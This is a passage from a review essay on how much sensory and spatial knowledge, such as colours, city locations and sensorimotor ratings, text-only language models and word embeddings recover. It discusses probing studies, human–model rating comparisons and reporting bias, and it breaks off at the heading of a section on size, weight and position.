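The third deletion removed far less text than the second but did more damage, so the amount of text removed can't alone explain the damage. The linking words themselves must matter. In the invented example, deleting every sentence with "ice" removes the first column and moves "blue" from −0.49 to −0.12 on the scale from cold to hot. "Blue" still scores colder than "red" because the other three columns also separate them.

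The first result is less surprising given how these models learn. As van Paridon and colleagues explain, the models are trained to predict the words around each word. Two words therefore become similar mainly by having the same neighbours, and appearing near each other adds little. The experiment shows that second-order links are enough for this kind of model, but not that a person learns nothing from hearing that lips turn blue with cold.

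In a further experiment, van Paridon and Lupyan recorded how each training sentence shifted "blue" along the line between hot and cold. All of the 1,000 most influential sentences contained "blue", "hot" or "cold", but only a few contained more than one of these words. One of the most influential described cold seaside air and mentioned no colour. The influential sentences were more likely than others to contain the students' linking words. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan published the full version of this research in 2025.

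### Do word patterns make inference unnecessary?

The animal study by Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people infer what an animal looks like from its kind. In 2019, two groups of researchers challenged this conclusion in letters to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the study.

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan, in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, argued that Kim and colleagues had dismissed patterns of language too quickly. They measured distances between animal names in word embeddings, which have no mechanism for drawing inferences. These distances correlated modestly but reliably with how both blind and sighted people had sorted the animals. The distances also matched animals to scales, skin, fur or feathers well above chance, based on, for example, whether "shark" was closer to "skin" or to "feathers". For words such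 as "twinkle" and "flare", embedding similarities correlated at 0.63 with blind people's judgments and 0.59 with sighted people's. The two groups' judgments correlated with each other at about 0.90.

Lewis and colleagues accept that people also use inference, but their most important point is that inference starts from something already learned. A person who reasons that ostriches have feathers because they are birds must first have learned that ostriches are birds, and word patterns contain that information as well.

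In *Reply to Lewis et al*, Kim, Elli and Bedny agreed that language is probably a key source but pointed out that, on every feature, blind and sighted people had more in common with each other than with the embeddings. The embeddings matched people fairly well on shape but poorly on skin texture, and they produced errors that no person made, such as that goldfish have feathers. The match on shape may itself depend on kinds of animal, because some of Lewis and colleagues' shape words, such as "fins" and "wings", largely identify the kind.

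Lewis and colleagues showed that word patterns contain a good deal of information about appearance and about kinds of animal, but not that blind people acquire it by tracking those patterns. The goldfish error suggests that people do something more than track word patterns, or at least track them much better than these models do.

The second challenge concerned Kim and colleagues' argument that blind people would know colours best if they learned from descriptions. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, checked how people describe animals in 750 million words of film and television subtitles. For 23 of the 30 animals, the colour mentioned most often was not the typical one; elephants, for example, were more often called white than grey. Only a quarter of all the colour descriptions gave the animal's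 typical colour. People seldom state what their listeners already know, and this affects many other ordinary facts too.

This much weakens the original argument from colour. If sighted people rarely mention that elephants are grey, blind people could depend entirely on remembered descriptions and still know little about elephants' colour. Ostarek and colleagues also object that learning by inference can't come first, since people presumably learn what kind of animal something is from language. They expect remembering descriptions and making inferences to depend on each other.

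However, blind people do not simply repeat the most common word pairings. *Reply to Ostarek et al* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) showed that when blind participants named animals' colours, they still gave the typical colour more often than the leading untypical one. Kim and colleagues think this is because listeners interpret what they hear. For example, someone who says "this crow is white" implies that most crows are not, and a mention of the Red Lion Hotel, or of hippos making pink milk, is not evidence of what colour lions or hippos are.

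These examples count against a learner that only tallies which words occur together, but they are weaker evidence against learners without explicit rules of inference in general. Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues (2024), in *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words*, note that embedding models can still contain the kind of knowledge that inference would produce. For example, if "robin" lies among the names of other birds, it will also be close to "feathers", without any reasoning step. A language model has a further advantage because it learns from whole sentences. It can learn that "this crow is white" and "crows are black" tend to be followed by different text, which a count of crows and colours would miss.

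Anceresi and colleagues also found some evidence that blind people are more sensitive to word patterns than sighted people are. They reanalysed an experiment in which 21 early-blind and 21 sighted Italians heard real and invented words and decided as quickly as possible which were real. Both groups recognised a word faster if it had close neighbours in an embedding model, and this effect was stronger in the blind group. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and recognising a word quickly is not the same as knowing what it describes. The result fits the idea that blind people rely more on language, but it doesn't show whether they learned about hippos this way.

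### Finding cities in text

Geography allows a stricter test because researchers can compare the answers with a map instead of with human ratings. Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan reported in 2009 that word patterns reveal the relative positions of cities. In 2012, Louwerse and Nick Benesh found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. Middle-earth is a useful case because nobody can have been there, so readers know its layout only from the book and its maps.

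This works mainly because writers tend to mention nearby places together. Suppose four towns lie along a road, and writers mention neighboring towns together 3 times, towns two places apart twice, and towns three places apart once. Each town has a count of 4 with itself.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

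Training a word embedding in effect compresses such a table into a few numbers per word. The best summary with two numbers per town uses two patterns called eigenvectors. Multiplying the table by an eigenvector returns the same pattern with every number scaled by the same factor. The strongest eigenvector here, (1, 1.22, 1.22, 1), mostly reflects how often writers mention each town. The second is (1, 0.41, −0.41, −1). For town A, multiplying the table by this pattern gives 4 × 1 + 3 × 0.41 − 2 × 0.41 − 1 × 1 = 3.41, and every other town's number also becomes 3.41 times as large. The second pattern puts the towns in the right order along the road, even though nobody wrote down where any town is, but it makes the middle gap about 40 per cent wider than the other two.

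Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove that word embeddings take on a predictable shape when the frequency with which words occur together depends only on how far apart the things they name are in space or time. Months form a circle, because December is as close to January as June is to July. Historical years form a smooth curve, and the latitude and longitude of cities become easy to read off. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (October 2026) extends the mathematics to other kinds of symmetry, including one that links musical chords, for which it derives the circle of fifths.

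Karkada and colleagues also deleted every sentence that named two months, and the months still formed a circle. They attribute this to a hidden factor that influences many words at once. The time of year, for instance, affects how often people write about snow, harvests and exams, and how often they name a month. This resembles the result for colours, where deleting the direct pairings changed little because so many indirect ones remained.

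### Coordinates inside a language model

Larger models contain much more precise geographical information. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for it in Pythia and Llama-2, two families of text-only language models. They noted that earlier studies had used only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. They used 39,585 places around the world, including cities, lakes and buildings.

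They used a *probe*, a simple formula that researchers fit to a model's internal numbers, or *activations*, in order to predict something about the input. Gurnee and Tegmark fed each name into the model and saved the activations at the end of the name, which in Llama-2 are a list of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. For most of the places, they then gave the probe the correct latitude and longitude and looked for the weights W that minimise

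‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here A holds the activations, Y holds the true coordinates, and the λ term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual places. Finally, they used those weights to predict the coordinates of places they had left out.

They measured success by R², which is 1 if every prediction is exact and 0 if the predictions are no better than always guessing the average location. The largest Llama-2 model reached 0.91 for places around the world and 0.86 for places in the United States, but only 0.36 within New York City, where most of the places are obscure. More complex probes did hardly any better, and asking the model for the coordinates also made little difference. Putting ten random words before a place's name made the predictions worse.

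A successful probe shows that a simple formula can extract information about location from the model's activations. It does not show that the model uses this information, or that it arranges places as a map does. Gurnee and Tegmark explain the second problem. If a model stored only the country of each place, a probe could learn from its training examples where each country is, and would then put every French town near the middle of France. The resulting map would look impressive, but its geometry would come from the coordinates researchers gave the probe.

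To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing would give 0.5. In the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 for places in the left-out country. The probe tended to put left-out countries in roughly the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself contains some geometry.

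### How much of the map do simple word patterns contain?

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the same test on simple word embeddings. He represented each place by averaging the embeddings of the words in its name. He also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate embedding for each Wikipedia article and can therefore distinguish places that share a name. The table covers the 5,984 test places that had all four kinds of representation.

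| Source of the numbers | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words in the name | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one embedding per place | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 |

Simple embeddings recover about half of the variation in location, and more if they distinguish places by article. Barenholtz also looked for the words that make this possible. The names of eastern places lay closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and the names of western places lay closer to the names of American universities. Southern places lay closer to words such as "dengue". Dengue occurs mainly in warm regions, so the word carries information about latitude even though no one writes it for that purpose.

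Barenholtz argues that the language models' advantage comes mostly from identifying the right country. Giving every place the average coordinates of its true country produces an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than Llama-2's. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlated with the true coordinates at only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, though GloVe's correlations were close to zero.

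Other results of his suggest that Llama-2 contains more detail than this. Barenholtz removed everything from its activations that a country label could predict and fitted a new probe to the remainder. Within countries, the new predictions correlated with the true latitude and longitude at 0.55 and 0.53. The original probe had probably captured mainly differences between countries, which account for nearly all the variation in a worldwide list. The score of 0.86 for American places also suggests more detail, because a country label cannot distinguish places within one country. Labels for individual states could still explain part of that score, and Barenholtz did not test simple embeddings on the American list.

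Barenholtz also left out whole continents when fitting the probes. Every representation, including Llama-2's, then did worse than guessing the average location. This rules out a map that any linear probe can read correctly after being fitted to only part of it. But the test is very demanding, because a probe fitted without any places in the Americas must predict longitudes far outside the range it was fitted to. The largest model he tested had 7 billion parameters, a tenth as many as the largest in the original study, so bigger models might do better.

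The two studies agree that Pythia, Llama-2 and the simple embeddings, which all learned from text alone, carry substantial information about where places are. The studies disagree about whether that information is a collection of regional associations or something closer to a map. The difference matters for questions that no text answers directly, such as which of two obscure villages in the same district is further north.

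Using semantic projection instead of a probe avoids the problem of supplying coordinates. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) choose a few examples from each end of a range, draw a line between them, and rank everything else along it. They report that this recovers meaningful geographic structure and the rough order of texts in time from commercial embedding models such as OpenAI's ada-002. Because the researchers supply only the ends of the line, the order in between must come from the embeddings. However, outsiders can use these models only through the companies' services, so results from them are weaker evidence about text alone than results from Pythia or Llama-2.

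Finding out whether a model uses such information requires changing its activations and observing what happens. Gurnee and Tegmark did this for time with a single unit in the smallest Llama-2 model, whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. Fixing that unit at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a famous work appeared. For comparison, they also changed nine other units in the same layer. This is evidence that the model uses information about dates, but it does not show that it uses geographical coordinates in the same way.

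Barenholtz suggests testing places that are not where their names and associated words would suggest. Paris, Texas, would be an example. A model that relies on the words that usually appear near "Paris" should place it too close to France, while one that identifies which town the text is about should place it north-east of Dallas.

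## Which sensory features do language models recover from text?

Text-only language models recover the broad arrangement of colours and much of how people rate the emotional content of words. Their ratings match people's less closely for the senses, and usually least closely for bodily actions, though results depend heavily on the model and on how researchers ask. There is no true value for how strongly people experience thunder through hearing, as there is for a place's coordinates, so researchers mostly measure how closely a model's ratings match people's.

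### Colour words and colour space

CIELAB, a standard colour space, gives every colour three coordinates: its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. The distance between two colours in this space roughly matches how different they look.

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared the CIELAB colour space with three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They used 330 colour chips that 51 speakers of American English had named, and placed each of 18 common colour words at the average CIELAB position of the chips given that name. They then put each word into the same 366 sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged each model's activations.

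Representational similarity analysis showed a modest match between BERT's representations of colours and CIELAB. BERT's best layer scored 0.24 on Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, which means that about 62 per cent of comparisons came out in the same order as in CIELAB, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The simple word-embedding model fastText scored 0.23. In both BERT and CIELAB, violet was close to purple, lavender and pink, and far from olive and black, but the order within such clusters was unreliable.

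In a second test, Abdou and colleagues fitted a linear probe to predict each chip's coordinates. After they subtracted the result for randomly shuffled colours, BERT scored 0.76 and ELECTRA scored 0.78. Much of this comes from how people named the chips. Abdou and colleagues represented each chip by mixing the embeddings of the names people gave it, so a chip that some people called blue and others green landed between the two. Even arbitrary embeddings would probably score well with this method. The language models' small lead over simple counts of neighbouring words, which scored between 0.70 and 0.72, is a better measure of what the models add.

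*Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) notes that researchers have since reported related findings for other language models.

*Beyond Color Geometry* describes a comparison of 16 networks in which CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, most closely matched people's judgments of colour similarity.

Newer text-only models do not match CIELAB much better. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) tested five of them, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on colour descriptions written by people. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the models' best layers scored 0.20 to 0.26 against CIELAB for samples of 122 English descriptions, and their last layers scored 0.08 to 0.17. Descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "dark green", matched three to four times better than descriptions without one, such as "dull teal".

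In three of the five models, the first layer gave the best match. This layer holds the embeddings of the separate word pieces before the model combines them. The match was worse in later layers, which prepare the prediction of the next word. Still, a probe on the sixth layer of one model, Mistral 7B, separated warm colours from cool ones with 96.7 per cent accuracy. The models carry coarse information about colour, although a probe could pass this test largely by learning which colour names are warm.

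### Colours as codes, flavours as names

Researchers can also ask a model how similar two sensations are. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 text descriptions of pairs of stimuli, included three human ratings as examples, and asked for a similarity rating from 0 to 1.

| Stimuli | Best correlation with people | Model |
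|---|---|---|
| 25 musical tones (pitch) | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| 8 tones of different loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| 14 colours | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| 16 spoken consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| 10 flavours | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| 12 musical instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The models could not have memorised the human data for pitch or consonants, because Marjieh and colleagues used newly collected ratings. The models' pitch ratings also reproduced the human tendency to hear tones exactly an octave apart as more alike than tones slightly closer together.

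However, the descriptions supplied some of the answer, because they gave colours as hexadecimal codes. Web designers use these codes to specify how much red, green and blue a screen should show. The code for red, #FF0000, means 255 units of red and nothing else, while the code for purple, #A020F0, means 160 of red, 32 of green and 240 of blue. A model can compare these numbers without learning anything about how red and purple look. Flavours such as quinine and instruments such as the oboe have names but no comparable code, which may be why their correlations were lower. Noise in the human data may also have lowered the correlations, since the consonant ratings from two halves of the listeners correlated at only 0.46.

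Arithmetic on codes cannot explain everything the models did with colours. When Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the same codes in English and in Russian, it grouped the colours differently in each language. In Russian, it separated light blue (*goluboy*) from darker blue (*siniy*) roughly as Russian speakers do. It also made mistakes, choosing "turquoise" for 46 of the 330 colours, whereas English speakers chose it for 15.

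Colour codes also give a text-only learner exact quantities, which everyday words do not. Many web pages contain these codes, often near words that describe what the page shows. Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024), in *Large Language Models estimate fine-grained human color-concept associations*, suggest that a model can use such codes in place of seeing colours. They asked GPT-4 how strongly it associated each of 71 codes with each of 70 concepts, from "banana" to "justice". Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.67 on average, while the ratings of two halves of the human group correlated with each other at 0.93.

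GPT-4's ratings matched people's best for concepts that people tie to a few particular colours. After accounting for this, Mukherjee and colleagues found no reliable difference between concrete and abstract concepts. For the published version, *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (2026), Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues also used GPT-4's ratings to choose colours for charts. People could work out what the colours meant, in some cases more easily than with colours chosen from human ratings.

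It is unclear how much of this GPT-4 learned from text. Hauptman and colleagues treated the version they used as text-only, but both Marjieh and colleagues and Mukherjee and colleagues say GPT-4 was also trained on images. Marjieh and colleagues doubt that images explain its lead over the older models, because the lead was as large for pitch (0.16) and taste (0.16) as for colour (0.15). GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 learned from text alone, and their answers still correlated with people's at above 0.6 for colour, pitch and loudness.

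### Thousands of words, eighteen scales

Colours and tones are a small part of what people know through their senses. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, studied much more of this knowledge by comparing human and model ratings of about 4,442 words.

Xu and colleagues took the human ratings from two published collections. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on general scales. The study used seven of those scales: how pleasant, exciting, controllable, large, masculine or feminine, concrete and easy to imagine the thing is. In the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience things through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions of five body parts. For example, they rated how much they experience a flower by smelling it or by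 using their torso.

Xu and colleagues put the same questions to four models. They describe GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 as trained only on text, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini as trained on images too. When asked about the senses, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing.

Average ratings by models and people mostly correlated at above 0.5 on the general scales and less on the others. But people also disagree with one another, more on some scales than others. So for each scale, Xu and colleagues compared how well pairs of people agreed with how well a single run of a model agreed with a single person. They counted the cases in which the model's agreement with people was not detectably lower than people's agreement with one another.

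| Scales | All four models | GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 only |
|---|---|---|
| General (7) | 16 of 28 | 6 of 14 |
| Senses (6) | 4 of 24 | 0 of 12 |
| Actions (5) | 2 of 20 | 0 of 10 |

All six successes for the senses and actions came from GPT-4. On vision, touch and hand actions, it agreed with individual people slightly more than those people agreed with each other. The two text-only models did not reach the human level on any sense or body part.

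A failure to detect a difference is weak evidence that two things are equal, especially in small samples. In the study by Xu and colleagues, this problem would make the main finding harder to detect. They had 22,730 pairs of people for each general scale but only 105 for each sense and 196 for each body part, so they should have been more likely to miss shortfalls for the senses and actions than for the general scales. The pattern also held when they adjusted for how concrete the words are.

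The decline from senses to actions is less consistent. Xu and colleagues also ran a representational similarity analysis, which combined the scales within each group. For the OpenAI models, the match was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the general scales, but about 0.21 lower for actions. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both senses and actions, with no reliable difference between the two.

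PaLM 2 may also have failed at the task itself. It returned no sensory ratings for nearly half the words, and its action ratings were almost unrelated to people's. A model that could follow the instructions should do better than that even without experience of movement, since kicking obviously involves the leg.

### Did images make the difference?

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5, and its lead was largest on scales closely tied to vision, such as how easy a thing is to imagine. The correlation between people's ratings on a scale and their ratings for vision explained 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's lead across scales, and 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's lead over PaLM 2. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that images help, but acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect.

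The comparison cannot isolate the effect of images because the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI has not published their sizes, their training texts or the full details of their later training on human feedback, and differences in any of these could improve sensory ratings. Visual scales gained most, but this would point to images only if a better text-only model gained evenly across all scales.

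Later results show that it need not. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) asked 21 models to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly they relate each noun to colour, sound or emotion. The table gives the correlations with human ratings for some of the models.

| Model | Takes images | Senses | Motion | Internal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | No | −0.16 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
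| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | No | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | No | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | Yes | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The correlation for the senses was 0.89 higher in the larger Llama model than in the smaller one, while the correlation for internal states hardly changed. Neither model takes images, so a stronger text-only model can produce a large gain concentrated on sensory scales. Qwen3 also did far better than a related model of the same size that takes images, although the two differ in other ways.

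Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performs about as well as GPT-4 on their ratings. They see this as support for their conclusion that language models struggle with the senses, but it also suggests that GPT-4 did not need images to do as well as it did. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) found that models trained on images were no better than others at rating how visual words are. Only controlled tests, which add images to a model and hold everything else fixed, can measure what images contribute.

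Larger models were still weak on motion, and some of the strongest models did worst. This result comes from a single scale, which rates whether a word relates to one's own movement, so it is weaker evidence than the results for the five body parts in the Lancaster Norms. Xu and colleagues suggest that models may do poorly on actions because people describe bodily movements less often in writing, or because knowledge of these movements depends more on having a body.

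### Missing, or just not expressed?

A low score can mean that a model lacks the relevant information, or that it has the information but does not use it when answering. The smaller Llama model's ratings for the senses were worse than useless, yet when Loyola and colleagues fitted a probe to a Llama 3.1 model of the same size, the probe separated warm from cool colours with 95 per cent accuracy. This task differs from rating how strongly a word relates to colour, but the result shows that the probed model had some information about colour.

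Chlapanis and colleagues tested the second possibility by also letting models answer freely. They asked each model to list four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a feeling of awe or a concert. Another model sorted the answers into sensorimotor content, internal states, social content and verbal associations, and the researchers compared the share of each type with its share in human answers to the same words.

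The larger Llama model had the best correlation, 0.375, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Models gave too many verbal associations and too few feelings, and larger models were no better. Sorting three models' answers by hand hardly changed the correlations. By contrast, the best model in the rating task reached 0.76. The ceiling set by human disagreement in that task was 0.89 according to the main text and 0.78 in the appendix. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover sensory and emotional content when a question names it, but do not draw on it the way people do when answering freely.

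This fits the evidence, but the two tasks differed in their words and scoring as well as in how open-ended they were, and the rating task included concrete nouns. Chlapanis and colleagues argue that the gap in free answers is specific to abstract concepts. Yet in a second listing experiment, models reached only 0.29 to 0.53 for concrete words too, while people reached more than 0.9.

Free answers may also depend on personal memories. A person asked about art can remember a particular concert, and a group of people will remember many different ones. A model has no such memories, and running it ten times does not reproduce the variety of ten people's experiences. It could have all the general knowledge that people have about art and still give a different mix of answers.

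Chlapanis and colleagues also examined the internal activations of two Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. For most scales, the best-matching feature correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, even for senses on which the models' own ratings were poor. This supports the idea that the models contain information that doesn't show up in their ratings, but picking the best of many features after seeing the scores exaggerates the match. Gemma 3 models of these sizes also take images as input, so the information may not have come from text.

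### What fine-tuning adds

If the information is already in the model, a little training in how to express it should improve the answers a great deal. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tried this in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which means they trained the existing model further on a small set of examples. The examples were human ratings of 2,358 English words for six senses and five body parts, 25,938 ratings in all.

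They then tested the model on 1,572 other words. In a representational similarity analysis, the model's match with people rose from 0.19 to 0.72. For "shouter", the original model gave similar ratings for everything, while the fine-tuned model gave high ratings for hearing and for actions of the mouth, as people do. The correlation for taste improved least, from 0.36 to 0.56. Wu and colleagues think this is because people rate most words near zero for taste, which leaves the model little to learn from.

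The improvement is only partly evidence of what the model had already learned, because the 25,938 human ratings are new information about human experience. They show how people use the scale and which kinds of word they rate highly for each sense. But they don't include "shouter", and to rate a new word like this correctly, the model must already associate it with the right things, such as voices and noise.

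Wu and colleagues fine-tuned another copy on Dutch ratings of the senses only, and its match with people's ratings of English words rose to 0.58. Its match for actions also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35, although its fine-tuning included no ratings of actions. Some of that gain may come from links between the scales, since people often handle the things they touch. A third copy, fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions about perception, improved very little at rating. Most of the gain therefore came from examples in the same format as the test, as one would expect if the original model's main difficulty was expressing an answer as a rating.

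Fine-tuning has the same problem that country labels caused for maps. A model that has stored only that a mango is a food could learn from the examples that foods score highly for taste and smell, then give every food the same high scores. In a test on thousands of assorted words, this would look like detailed sensory knowledge. Ranking items within a category, such as fruits by how strongly they smell, would be a harder test.

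GPT-4o-mini accepts images as input, so its success does not show that the information came from text. The larger Llama model is better evidence on that point because it accepts no images and still reached 0.73 for the senses without fine-tuning on ratings for the task.

The Llama model's training text may have included published tables of ratings. This is much less of a concern for simple word embeddings, from which Grand and colleagues recovered the sizes of animals. Neither result is decisive alone, but together they make it likely that text conveys at least the broad sensory differences between words.

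## What does text leave unsaid about ordinary objects?

People seldom write down what they expect their readers to know, so text gives a distorted picture of ordinary objects. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term *reporting bias* for the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it. In roughly a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 0.7 million times. "Was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time".

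A simple way to model the bias is to multiply two numbers:

mentions = occurrences × chance that a writer mentions each one

Suppose a flock has 95 white sheep and 5 black ones, and writers describe every sheep once. They mention a white sheep's colour 1 per cent of the time and a black sheep's colour 60 per cent of the time.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep in the flock | 95 | 5 |
| Chance that a writer mentions the colour | 1% | 60% |
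| Expected mentions of the colour | 0.95 | 3 |

About three quarters of the mentions (3 out of 3.95) are of "black", although only one sheep in twenty is black. A learner that treated the share of mentions as the share of sheep would conclude that most of the flock is black.

To undo the distortion, the learner has to divide each count by the chance of a mention: 0.95 / 0.01 = 95 white sheep and 3 / 0.6 = 5 black sheep. Knowing only the ratio of the two chances, 60 to 1 here, would be enough to work out the proportions, but the learner can't get that ratio from the counts. A flock of 76 black and 24 white sheep would produce the same counts if writers mentioned both colours about 4 per cent of the time. Counting the sheep that writers describe without a colour doesn't help either, because there are about 96 of them in both cases.

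Gordon and Van Durme also give real figures for crashes, from which it is possible to work out how unevenly people report them.

| | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The last column is only a rough guide to reporting, since the text also covers other years and countries, and many pages can describe the same crash. Still, a plane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. Because someone counted the crashes and published the statistics, a learner that understood them could correct its impression of how dangerous planes are from text alone. Reporting bias is a serious problem for a learner that counts mentions, but less so for one that can use a sentence such as "most sheep are white".

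### Clues in what people do write

Whether people mention something depends on more than how unusual it is. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that people also report things they value, even unsurprising ones, and leave out unusual things that are trivial. A report on a forest fire will list the houses it destroyed but not the chipmunks it killed, and people rarely write about a scratch on someone's arm. What gets mentioned also differs between an encyclopedia, a novel and a sports page, so no single correction works for all subjects and kinds of text.

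However, some sentences reveal what the writer takes for granted. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. "The tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have them, since otherwise the writer would have no reason to mention it. A learner that only counts which words occur together misses these implications, as with the white crow discussed earlier.

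Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested whether language models of the time could use such clues. They gave several models an event with two possible causes or effects and checked which completed sentence each model rated as more probable. They then added sentences about disappointed expectations, such as "this happened, yet surprisingly that did not". The additions usually made the models slightly worse at the task. For example, the models could rate it as plausible that a cook had run out of onions and yet, surprisingly, had dry eyes. They had learned the link between onions and watering eyes but did not account for the cook having no onions.

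Shwartz and Choi also compared how often people do various things in a lifetime with the probabilities that three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, assigned to them. The models were more accurate than raw word counts for some common actions, such as blinking and eating, but exaggerated the frequency of rare events such as dying even more than the counts did. On a measure of distance from the true frequencies, where 0 is a perfect match, word counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 3.77. Part of the problem was the training data. BERT was trained partly on Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people, and RoBERTa, which was trained on web text, overestimated how often people are murdered or arrested.

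### Green bananas

Colour is a good test case because the true answer is easy to collect. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked online workers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 basic colours. Bananas are typically yellow, but "green banana" was more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. In the same collection, writers put a colour word directly before the names of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots and spinach, 5.6 per cent of the time, compared with 20.3 per cent for objects that can be any colour, such as shirts and cars.

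For the 198 objects with a single typical colour, picking the colour that most often comes before the object's name gave the right answer 43.9 per cent of the time. The best versions of three text-only models did no better, with RoBERTa scoring 42.9 per cent, GPT-2 40.4 and ALBERT 34.3. Their answers also correlated more strongly with the word counts (about 0.63) than with people's ratings (about 0.40). Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias inherently limits what models can learn from text alone.

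A year later, tests of two much larger text-only models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, overturned the result for colour. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) gave both models the same objects, with five sample answers in the prompt.

| Text-only model | Parameters (billions) | Correct colour, single-colour objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, second-largest version | 6.7 | 53.5% |
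| GPT-3, largest version | 175 | 82.3% |
| PaLM, smallest version | 8 | 53.0% |
| PaLM, middle version | 62 | 73.2% |
| PaLM, largest version | 540 | 80.8% |

The comparison even favoured the older models, because Paik and colleagues used the best of several phrasings for each object, while Liu and colleagues used only one. Across all 521 objects, larger versions of PaLM agreed more with people and slightly less with the word counts. Without the sample answers, the largest models did worse (71.2 per cent for GPT-3 and 53.0 per cent for PaLM), so some of the improvement comes from showing the model what kind of answer to give.

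So the books and web pages did contain enough information about typical colours, and the smaller models had failed to extract it. Liu and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that counts of adjacent words miss longer passages, such as a paragraph that describes a bowl of fruit. The second is that the question asked about "most" bananas, and writers may seldom use "most" when they describe an unusual colour. If the first is right, a large model has only memorised more of the text, while the second would mean it has learned how people signal that something is typical. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and it reveals little about shades, since "scarlet" was not among the 11 colours.

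### Size, weight and position

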